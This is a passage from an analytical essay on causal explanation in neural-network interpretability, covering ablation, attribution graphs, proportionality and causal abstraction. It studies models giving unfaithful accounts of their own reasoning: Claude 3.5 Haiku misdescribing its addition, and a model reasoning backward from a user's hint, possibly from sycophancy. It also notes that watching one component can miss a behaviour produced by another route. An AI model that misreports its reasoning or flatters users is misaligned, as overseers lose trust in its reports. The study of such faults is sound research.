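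For some purposes it doesn't matter which component produced the output. An engineer who wants to prune a network needs a smaller one that performs the same task, and the circuit containing only *M2* does so perfectly. Once *M1* is removed, *M2* is the cause of the pruned network's output, but it would be wrong to treat it as the cause of the original network's output.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. They cite a dispute over a method whose interventions may activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Its defenders replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. That defence is reasonable if the people using the explanation will make the same interventions.

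Other uses require more. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability has to disable every branch that can produce it, so completeness matters more than faithfulness. Someone who monitors the intact model by watching *M2* will see nothing, because *M2* stays at 0 while *M1* produces the behavior.

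## Attribution graphs, intermediate steps and switches

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output on one prompt, whereas a circuit score covers a whole task and depends on what the circuit does after researchers have disabled everything else. Researchers build the graph by holding parts of the network at their values from that run, much as Halpern's 2015 definition holds variables fixed to uncover a preempting cause. The graphs can therefore show causes that ablation misses, but they introduce other errors.

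### How researchers build the graph

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using features, nearly all of which are inactive on any given token. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and all later ones.

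Replacing every block with its imitation gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

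A replacement whose output differs from the original's half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers make a *local* version for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns (the weights that each head gave to each position) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the network rescales its residual stream) at their values from the original run. Wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output, an *error node* adds the missing amount. The local version then matches the original's activations and output exactly, but only because of these corrections. Ameisen and colleagues stress that the two models may still work differently.

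With these parts fixed, the inputs to each feature simply add up. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source and *w* is the combined strength of all the linear routes between the two. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

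A full graph can have millions of edges. The researchers prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths, and by default remove about nine in ten nodes. They then manually group features with similar roles and label each group, such as "say a capital".

Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of features rather than errors. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The *replacement score* is stricter, because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. On one example prompt, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 when each layer had a separate transcoder. Pruning lowers completeness; on another prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55.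 Neither score measures whether the original network works the way the graph describes.

To check that, the researchers changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When they made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

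Like the graph, these interventions normally keep the attention patterns fixed. They also clamp activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the effects on the model's actual output the most important evidence. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. According to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

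### Freezing as a witness

The frozen parts of the graph act like a witness in Halpern's 2015 definition, because they stay at their actual values while the researcher asks what a feature contributed. These parts include the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and error nodes. The graph also shows only active features by default, which in effect holds the inactive ones at 0.

Hitchcock (2001) used a similar idea in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A route from a cause to an outcome is *active* if the outcome depends on the cause when every intermediate event off that route keeps its actual value. In the trainee assassin case, the supervisor didn't shoot. If we hold that fixed, the victim dies only if the trainee shoots, so the route from the trainee's shot to the death is active.

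Four small networks show where this helps. In each, *X* = 1 and the output *Y* = 1. In the last two, an attention head gives weight *a* to the value *P1* at one position and weight 1 − *a* to the value *P2* at another.

| Case | Equations | *Y* if *X* is set to 0 and everything else responds | Contribution of *X* in the graph | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *M* = *B* and not *X*; *Y* = *X* + *M*; *B* = 1 | 1 | 1 | cause |
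| Switch between features | *C1* = *X*; *C2* = 1 − *X*; *Y* = *C1* + *C2* | 1 | 1 | not a cause |
| Switch between positions | *a* = *X*; *Y* = *a* *P1* + (1 − *a*) *P2*; *P1* = *P2* = 1 | 1 | none | not a cause |
| Choice of position that matters | the same, with *P1* = 1 and *P2* = 0 | 0 | none | cause |

Ablating *X* gives the wrong answer only in the first case, where the backup *M* takes over. The graph gets that case right because *M* was inactive, so the graph omits it. But it treats the switch between features the same way. *C2* was inactive, so the graph shows *X* contributing to the output through *C1* and doesn't show that the other setting would also have produced the output. Halpern's 2015 definition also counts *X* as a cause in both cases. Lee and Bareinboim's limit on witnesses would exclude the switch, but an attribution graph has no such limit.

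In the last two cases, *X* acts only by directing attention, so freezing the attention pattern removes it from the graph. This is harmless when both positions hold the same information, but otherwise the graph leaves out a but-for cause. *X* would count as a cause under Halpern's definition, which allows any witness, including none, whereas the graph always uses the same one.

The graph can also miss causes that work by keeping a feature inactive. Suppose two heads feed the OR gate described earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). With both heads active, *x* = 2 and the inner unit is inactive. A transcoder feature that matches this unit would also be inactive, so the graph would show no path through it from either head. Ameisen and colleagues describe a comparable case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "can't answer" features are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a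 question about Michael Jordan omits the suppressed features unless someone adds them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

Within these limits, an attribution graph could help with the triangle problem. A graph for the final "30" would show a path from the 30 in the reasoning if the model copied it, and from the 5 and the 12 in the question if it recalled the answer directly. If both sources contributed, it would probably show both paths. But the graph would not explain why the model attended to the text.

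### What chose the attention pattern

Ameisen and colleagues found that in many cases this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". One prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It omits the step that needs explaining, which is that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".

The attribution graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens after "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions indicated that three "correct answer" features were crucial, probably because they directed attention. This graph would provide very little evidence about whether the model had used a hint or its own knowledge.

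In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues tried to make Haiku refuse a disguised request for bomb-making instructions by strengthening a "make a bomb" feature. The strengthening caused a refusal only when they let the attention patterns change in response. They would have missed the effect with their usual interventions, which freeze those patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a way to trace attention. Before normalisation, a head's score for attending from position *i* to position *j* has the form

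score = *xᵢ*ᵀ *Q* *xⱼ*

where *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the residual streams at the two positions and *Q* is a fixed matrix. Each stream is a sum of contributions, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the Aunt Sally case, one such pair might be "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and several heads may share the work.

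Later work simplifies attention patterns but does not fully explain them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves a model with far fewer attention links. To account for 90% of the attribution, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than GPT-2 and 3.4 times fewer heads. This makes it easier to see which links carried an influence, but does not explain why the heads formed those links, and the result applies to the retrained model rather than the original. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically groups and labels the parts of a graph, still blocks attribution through the part of attention that determines which positions a head attends to.

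Tracing attention would add the missing cause in the last row of the table. It would give the right answer in the third row only if it also counted the attention *X* takes away from the second position. A graph that recorded only the attention *X* adds to the first position would wrongly show the switch as a cause.

### Dallas, addition and a hinted answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". The attribution graph shows a two-step path, in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also shows direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which could be a memorised shortcut.

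The interventions support the two-step path. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is good evidence that the model can use the intermediate step to choose a capital. But like an edit to reasoning text, it shows which path prevails when the two conflict. In the original run, both paths favoured Austin, and the shortcut might have been enough to produce that answer. The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, which could overcome a shortcut that would have survived simply removing them.

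A direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is only weak evidence that the model skipped the intermediate steps. A cross-layer feature can write directly to many later layers, so a series of steps in the original network may appear as one long connection. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders had a path of seven steps through "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. An explanation that mentions only Texas may be leaving out a second cause, but the graph alone can't establish that.

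For 36 + 59, one of the two main paths estimates the rough size of the sum and the other works out that it ends in 5. The model needs both to reach 95, so neither is a backup for the other. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, while the features for the rough size hardly changed. Suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same logic the answer should have been 92. The separation between the paths is well supported, but the graph doesn't predict the exact effect of every change.

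Haiku's own account was that it had added the digits and carried the 1. Barez and colleagues class this as a failure of completeness, because the account omits the lookup features, and describe explanations of this kind as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous, because if the graph is right, the account also includes steps the model didn't take. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the graph shows no carrying or separate addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active when they asked the question in the conversation where Haiku gave this account, so the mismatch isn't just a result of comparing different prompts.

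In the third case, the trigonometry problem, Haiku worked backwards from a hint. It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The graph shows the "4" from the hint and the "5" from the next step combining to produce 0.8, which the model presented as the cosine. Suppressing any of these groups of features made 0.8 less likely. Whenever the researchers changed the hinted answer, the model reasoned its way to the new one. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it kept the right value whatever the hint.

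This is the best supported of the three cases because changing the hint tests the dependence without freezing anything. The graph also shows the route from the hint to the 0.8, but not why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, played a role, but their method can't trace that influence.

### Why a chain of causes can fail

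It is natural to assume that the first node on a path caused the last. An example from Ned Hall shows why this can be wrong. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked, but the boulder didn't cause him to survive. With *F* for the boulder falling, *D* for ducking and *S* for survival, the equations are

*D* = *F*; *S* = *D* or not *F*

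Causation is *transitive* if a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. Lewis's 1973 theory makes it transitive by definition, so it counts the boulder as a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept that causation isn't always transitive under their definitions.

Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives conditions under which the inference is safe. Mueller restates two sets of them for a chain from *A* to *B* to *C*. In the first, the actual value *a₁* leads to *b₁*, and *b₁* leads to *c₁*. There must also be an alternative value *a₂* that leads to *b₂*, and *a₂* and *b₂* together must lead to a *c₂* different from *c₁*. The hiker's case fails this test because he still survives if the boulder doesn't fall and he doesn't duck.

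The second set is easier to apply to a graph:

1. For every value that *B* can take, some value of *A* produces it.
2. Every causal path from *A* to *C* goes through *B*.

The boulder breaks the second condition, because it threatens the hiker directly as well as making him duck. Another example Hitchcock discusses breaks the first. A dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left hand. The bite affects which hand he uses, and the explosion depends on his pressing the button, but the bite doesn't cause the explosion. Nothing the dog does in this story can stop him from pressing it.

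Mueller expects networks to rarely satisfy either set of conditions, partly because there are so many paths between any two neurons. The entire residual stream could serve as a bottleneck that everything has to pass through, and Mueller suggests that chains through it would be transitive. But a bottleneck guarantees only the second condition. A feature could change the residual stream from one vector to another when both lead to "Austin", as in the dog bite example. The first set is easier to satisfy than Mueller implies. In a single run without random sampling, the rest of the input is fixed and each value of *A* determines *B*, so the only remaining check is whether the final output changes.

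An attribution graph can make the boulder look very important. If we write its equations as *D* = *F* and *S* = 1 − *F* + *D*, the boulder's direct effect on survival is −1 and its effect through ducking is +1, so they cancel. The pruning method of Ameisen and colleagues replaces edges with their absolute values and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. *F* and *D* then each account for half the input to *S*, and *F* accounts for all the input to *D*. Ignoring the constant, the influence of *F* on *S* is

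0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

which is the highest possible score for a node with no net effect. The researchers sometimes set negative edges to zero instead, but the result is again 1. The method would keep this node when pruning the graph. Their influence scores predicted the effects of ablation better than simpler measures did, so complete cancellation is probably not the norm, but a good average correlation doesn't rule it out on a particular prompt.

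The choice of features can create the same problem. Giving each railway track its own variable made the switch a cause under Halpern's definitions, and giving each of the terrorist's hands its own variable makes the bite a cause of the explosion. Hitchcock rejects that model of the bite, but transcoders produce something similar, because they often split a single concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Anything that changes which "during" feature is active could appear in the graph as a cause of the word, even if the model would have written it either way.

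Requiring every component to affect the output avoids this mistake but can leave out the steps that activate those components. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. Researchers had found a circuit in which a fourth-layer attention feature promoted the next item in a sequence. The feature had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't show how the model recognised a sequence. Mueller reran the same method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the output. The new circuit had first-layer features for particular numbers, second-layer features for lists of numbers in any order and third-layer features for increasing sequences, as well as a parallel chain that began with commas.

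The earlier circuit left out these steps even though they explain one of its main components. But the new search also found features for citations, which may reflect the sample of text rather than how the model generally continues a list. Mueller recommends including some local causes like these and testing them on a different kind of text.

### What a path supports

A path from *X* to an answer supports the claim that *X* contributed through the features shown, with the frozen parts held at their actual values. Until an intervention confirms this claim in the original model, it applies only to the replacement model. The path doesn't imply that the answer would have been different without *X*. If the graph shows no path, *X* may still have influenced the answer by directing attention or suppressing another feature.

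A researcher would learn more by running the original network twice, removing *X* both times. The first run keeps the attention patterns and inactive features fixed, and the second lets everything respond. If the answer changes in the second run, *X* was a but-for cause, whether or not the graph shows it. If the answer changes only in the first run, something else in the network produced the same answer in the second, and *X* was either a preempting cause or a switch.

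To tell preemption from a switch, the researcher can look for a variable that the second route needs and *X* doesn't control. In the preemption case above, that variable is *B*. Removing either *X* or *B* alone doesn't change the output, but removing both does, and *X* is a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's definition. The switch between features has no such variable. In a real network, though, the second route will always need other inputs, just as each circuit of a light needs electricity, and the researcher has to choose whether to include them in the causal model. Hitchcock would leave out possibilities too far-fetched to take seriously, but it is hard to say which activations in a network are far-fetched.

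### Sentences that choose a method

Reasoning text contains switches too. In the triangle problem, a model might write that it will use Pythagoras' theorem, or that it recognises a 5-12-13 triangle. Either sentence leads to a third side of 13 and an answer of 30. Suppose the model follows its written steps. Choosing the theorem causes the line 25 + 144 = 169, and the final answer depends on that line, since a mistake there could change it, but the answer doesn't depend on the choice of method.

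The sentence about Pythagoras is only a switch if both methods would give the same answer in that run. If the model would otherwise have misremembered the third side, the sentence was a but-for cause of the right answer. A method that is usually more reliable can therefore be a but-for cause in some runs and only a switch in others.

Tests that remove or replace single sentences and check whether the answer changes give a score of zero to a sentence that acts as a switch. The score correctly indicates that the sentence didn't cause the answer, but it doesn't show that the sentence is unfaithful, because the sentence may accurately report how the model reached 30. If the model had written that it would use Pythagoras and then relied on memory, the sentence would misreport the route and still score zero.

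Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, score the steps differently. They split a chain of thought after each step and have a language model write another continuation that contains a deliberate error. The model then judges which continuation follows better from the steps before the split. In one problem, a right triangle has sin *D* = 0.7 and a side *EF* of 7 opposite that angle. The original reasoning finds a hypotenuse of 10 and a third side of √51. The altered version confuses the hypotenuse with the third side and gives 10. Slightly simplified, the score is

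*F* = (comparisons won by the original continuation) / (all comparisons)

A sentence that chooses between two sound methods would probably do well on this test. The test compares the original continuation only with versions that contain errors, never with a correct solution by the other method, so it can't detect that the choice made no difference to the answer. It also can't check whether the model used the method it named, because the judge sees only the text. Sun and colleagues call the score "intra-chain faithfulness", but their definition requires the steps to be correct. A model that made a mistake and reported it accurately would lose marks, while an invented but valid derivation could score highly.

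Tracing the model's internals while it writes checks a stated method more directly. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in the reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. For the triangle, such graphs might show whether the 13 came from the written 169 or from features for a familiar triangle. They could support the sentence about Pythagoras as a description of how the model reached 13, even though the answer didn't depend on that sentence. But a model draws on its earlier reasoning through attention, so a graph computed with frozen attention patterns could confirm that the 169 contributed to the 13 without showing why the model attended to it.

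## How detailed a cause should be

An explanation can name a real cause but describe it in too much or too little detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. Saying that it pecked because the target was scarlet wrongly implies that it would have ignored a crimson one. Saying that it pecked because the target was coloured wrongly implies that it would have pecked at a blue one. Saying that it pecked because the target was red avoids both errors. Under the requirement philosophers call *proportionality*, a description of a cause should include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more.

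James Woodward restates the requirement in terms of interventions, such as changing the colour of the target and watching what the pigeon does. Other things being equal, we should prefer the causal claim that more fully conveys which of these changes would alter the pigeon's behaviour.

A simple score shows how this works. Take each description as a prediction that the pigeon pecks at targets that fit it and at no others, and count the correct predictions over four colours:

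| Target | Pigeon | "Scarlet" | "Red" | "Coloured" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | pecks | right | right | right |
| crimson | pecks | wrong | right | right |
| blue | doesn't peck | right | right | wrong |
| green | doesn't peck | right | right | wrong |
| Score | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

If crimson targets never occur, "scarlet" and "red" tie at 3 out of 3, even though the pigeon hasn't changed. This is because the score depends on which alternatives we count. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) uses a more general framework, causal Bayes nets, which combine causal graphs with probabilities.

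Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that the interventionist standard recommends explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly empty. If the only targets are scarlet and blue, the score gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet". But if we also include targets with seed on them, and the pigeon pecks at those too, "red or covered in seed" beats "red". As we keep adding ways to make the pigeon peck, the highest-scoring description becomes "something that makes it peck", which sorts every case correctly but explains nothing.

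### Causation or good explanation

Suppose a picture weighing 32 pounds falls off a hook that can hold only 20. According to *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Yablo's constraint implies that the picture's weighing more than 20 pounds caused the fall and that its weighing 32 pounds did not. Yablo used the constraint to argue that a mental cause can sometimes exclude the underlying physical details. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) defends a weaker view, on which both claims about the picture can be true but one is better suited to explanation. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) follow Woodward and treat the "scarlet" and "red" causal claims about the pigeon as both true.

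The formal definitions of actual causation fit the weaker view. If one variable records the exact colour, the value "scarlet" is a cause of the pecking under Halpern's 2015 definition, which requires only that some other value, such as blue, would have prevented the pecking. The definition's minimality condition removes unnecessary variables, but it can't remove unnecessary detail from a variable's value.

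The weaker view also suits neural networks better. If overly specific causes didn't count as causes, the exact activations that researchers patch would not be causes of the answer, even though replacing them changes it. But true causal claims can still give a reader false expectations. Harding and colleagues model this as a conversation. The listener knows that the pigeon pecked at a scarlet target but not whether it would also peck at crimson or blue. If a well-informed, helpful speaker says "because it was scarlet", the listener concludes that only scarlet would have made the pigeon peck, since otherwise the speaker would have chosen a broader word.

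### The wrong level for a model

In the triangle problem, "the model added 5, 12 and 13" is a more useful explanation of the answer 30 than either a list of thousands of feature activations or "the model did arithmetic." The list might be accurate, but rewording the question would change many of the activations without changing the answer. "The model did arithmetic" is too general, because it would be just as true if the model had added only the two legs and answered 17.

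Strictly, "the model added three sides that sum to 30" is even more proportionate, since sides of 10, 10 and 10 would give the same answer. Abstracting further leads to Franklin-Hall's problem. "The network was in a state that made 30 the most likely token" is true in exactly the runs that produce 30, but it only restates the outcome. So an explanation has to be proportionate and also describe how the model reached the answer.

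Ablation scores can reward detail that the answer doesn't depend on. In this invented network, one component, *R*, responds to any shade of red, and another, *S*, responds only to scarlet. The network answers "peck" if *R* + *S* − 2 is positive:

| Target | *R* | *S* | *R* + *S* − 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 4 | 1 | 3 | peck |
| crimson | 4 | 0 | 2 | peck |
| blue or green | 0 | 0 | −2 | don't peck |

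On the scarlet target, the full network's total is 3, and setting both components to zero gives −2. A circuit containing only *R* gives 2, so its faithfulness score is

(2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8

Adding *S* raises the score to 1. The added detail is true, since *S* was active and contributed to the total. But "*R* and *S* were both active" wrongly predicts that the network won't peck at crimson, so it is right about three of the four colours, while "*R* was active" is right about all four.

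The conflict arises because the score measures the total, and *S* made a difference to the total but not to the answer. Penalizing size would discourage researchers from adding *S*, but size is only a rough guide to proportionality. An explanation with fifty components can be proportionate if the answer depended on all fifty.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is the main formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose it as a foundation for interpretability research. A researcher starts with a high-level model *H* of the network *L*, such as an algorithm *L* might be using, and an *alignment* between the two. The alignment assigns each variable in *H* its own set of neurons and translates their activations into values of that variable. Some neurons can remain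 unassigned.

*H* is an abstraction of *L* if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm:

τ(*L* after intervention *i*) = *H* after intervention ω(*i*)

Here τ translates states of the network and ω translates interventions.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm is

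*Y1* = (*X1* = *X2*); *Y2* = (*X3* = *X4*); *Z* = (*Y1* = *Y2*)

Suppose the alignment assigns four neurons to *Y1*. To test the alignment, a researcher runs the network on a *base* input of two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". The researcher then runs it on a *source* input whose first pair is a square and a pentagon, and copies the four neurons' activations into the base run. This is an *interchange intervention*. In the algorithm, this makes *Y1* false, like *Y2*, so the output should change to "true".

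The network does the same, because Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues designed it by hand to follow the algorithm. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to combine a base with separate sources for *Y1* and *Y2*. The network and the algorithm give the same result for all of them.

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that comes with a prediction of what the new output should be. It uses only activations that the network reaches on some input, so it is less disruptive than setting neurons to zero, but it can still combine activations that would never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common intervention methods often push a network's representations away from their natural distribution, though it classes some of these shifts as harmless.

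Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

IIA = (interventions after which *L* and *H* give the same output) / (all interventions tested)

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present this as one way to make faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had asked. In their general version, the researcher chooses how to compare the two models' states, how often to test each intervention and how to summarise the results. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA measures only how often the two models' outputs agree, which provides no evidence about what happens inside the network.

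### What the accuracy captures

Any alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect the third to Yablo's pigeon example, because "red" merges scarlet and crimson.

Suppose a network that behaves like the pigeon has an internal variable for the exact shade, and a researcher copies this variable from a source run into a base run for all 16 combinations of the four colours. A high-level model with the values "red" and "not red" predicts the output correctly in all 16. A model with "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails whenever the source is crimson, so its accuracy is 12/16. A model that treats all colours alike has an accuracy of 8/16. These proportions are the same as in the earlier score.

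But a high-level model with four separate values for the four shades also gets 16 out of 16. The errors above all come from merging colours that the network treats differently, and IIA doesn't fall when a model separates colours that the network treats alike. Even the complete network counts as a perfect abstraction of itself. Proportionality rules out both too little detail and too much, but IIA only penalises too little, so the researcher also has to prefer simpler models.

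A perfect abstraction can also lose information about actual causes. In the rock-throwing example, a model without the variables for the two hits correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the throws, but it can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. High accuracy establishes the general claim that *H* describes what would happen under the tested interventions, but it can leave open which of two routes produced the outcome on a particular occasion.

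The theory doesn't tell researchers where to get *H* either. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a forum essay, argues that people define causal variables subjectively, before any causal inference. That may overstate the point, since interventions can rule out a bad choice of variables, but they can leave several good ones.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A puzzle from an online forum shows how an abstraction can pass every test and still name the wrong cause. Take a network with two inputs:

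*X3* = *X1*; *X4* = *X2*; *X5* = *X3*

The output, *X5*, depends on *X1* and not on *X2*. Now suppose that the two inputs are always equal, so the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The proposed high-level model is a chain:

*Y2* = *Y1*; *Y3* = *Y2*

The alignment matches *Y1* to *X2* (the idle input), *Y2* to *X3*, and *Y3* to *X5*. Without interventions, the chain gives the right values on both inputs. With input (0, 0) and *X3* set to 1, the network has *X2* = 0, *X3* = 1 and *X5* = 1. Setting *Y2* to 1 in the chain gives the matching values 0, 1 and 1. The other interventions on *Y2* match too, so the chain is a valid abstraction, although it implies that *X2* determines the output. The mistake shows only on an input such as (1, 0), where the chain predicts an output of 0 and the network gives 1.

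One reply is that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs, and that for any abstraction we could invent a new input on which it fails. Another is to attach a condition to the explanation, here "valid when *X1* = *X2*", under which the chain predicts every output correctly. The puzzle's author answers that correct predictions aren't enough, because the chain misdescribes how the network works even on the two permitted inputs.

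That answer seems right for faithfulness, because someone who asks what led to the output wants to hear about *X1*, even if the two inputs never differ. The puzzle has the same source as the tie between "scarlet" and "red" when crimson never occurs. Its consequences are worse, because the explanation names something that had no influence, whereas "scarlet" and "red" both referred to the colour that the pigeon saw.

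The usual definitions of actual causation avoid the error because they allow an intervention on *X2* alone. If *X1* stays at 1 and *X2* changes to 0, the output stays at 1. Researchers can often intervene this way in a real network. If a prompt states a suggested answer in both the user's message and a file, they can edit one copy, even if no ordinary prompt would contain conflicting copies.

### Alignments that do the work themselves

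A more general objection concerns how complicated an alignment is allowed to be. Variables in trained networks rarely have dedicated neurons, so researchers usually rotate the activation vector and look for variables in the new coordinates, using a method called distributed alignment search that learns the rotation by training. A rotation is a linear map, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

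In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They also assume that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

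The last two assumptions suggest why the result holds. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can recover it and compute what the algorithm would do. If every output is reachable, the map can then select an activation that produces the required output, so the map contains the algorithm as much as the network does.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. They compared Pythia language models on the indirect object task with an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size, and it matched them perfectly when their weights were random. The largest model began to get the task right at about step 3,000, but with the most complex map, the algorithm matched it with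 nearly perfect accuracy throughout training.

If a model can't do a task, it isn't using this algorithm to do it, so these scores can't measure faithfulness. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests they had learned part of the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma, because researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, while researchers who allow any map learn nothing from a successful fit. Researchers who train probes faced a similar trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Sutter and colleagues say they never settled it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, holds that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers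 can extract. The result complicates this view, because an explanation that fits a network only through a powerful map may have come from the map.

The theorem proves that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. On the shapes task, one deliberately odd algorithm, which copies the first input and computes everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. In another experiment on the indirect object task, the maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from training.

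### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it undermines the theory. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which threatened to make it trivially true that a physical system implements a computation. On their account, a network *implements* an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some permitted class of maps. Even a strange map gives researchers real control, since they can use it to produce every change that the algorithm describes, but it may not give them a good explanation.

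They illustrate this with a circuit for the task of comparing two pairs, where *A1* to *A4* are the inputs and *C* is the output:

*D1* = (*A1* = *A2*); *D2* = 1 if both pairs match or neither does; *C* = *D2*

The circuit computes the final answer in one step and never uses *D1*. But if we define *B1* = *D1* and *B2* = (*D1* = *D2*), we recover the two-step algorithm *C* = (*B1* = *B2*). Some interventions then become odd. For example, to set *B1* to 0, a researcher has to fix *D1* and also give *D2* a new equation that ignores the first pair.

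Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that people may not want to say this circuit uses the two-step algorithm, and they attribute the reluctance to ideas about good explanation. If the explanation is meant to be faithful, it has a more specific fault, which is that it is wrong about what led to the answer, whether or not the circuit "implements" the algorithm in a broad sense. It assigns the first step of the computation to *D1*, but changing *D1* alone never changes the output.

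They propose that a good explanation should be compact and predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm should also handle pairs of arrows, once the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the first test didn't show that the child was using that algorithm. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how a language model handles unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

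This is a good reply to the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, whose maps failed on new names. It also handles the equal-inputs puzzle if an input such as (1, 0) turns up. If the inputs never differ in use, a researcher can't tell from better predictions which one mattered and still has to change them separately. Linear maps aren't a complete answer either. Geiger, Harding and Icard point to small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, though they know of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

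### When a coarse sentence misleads

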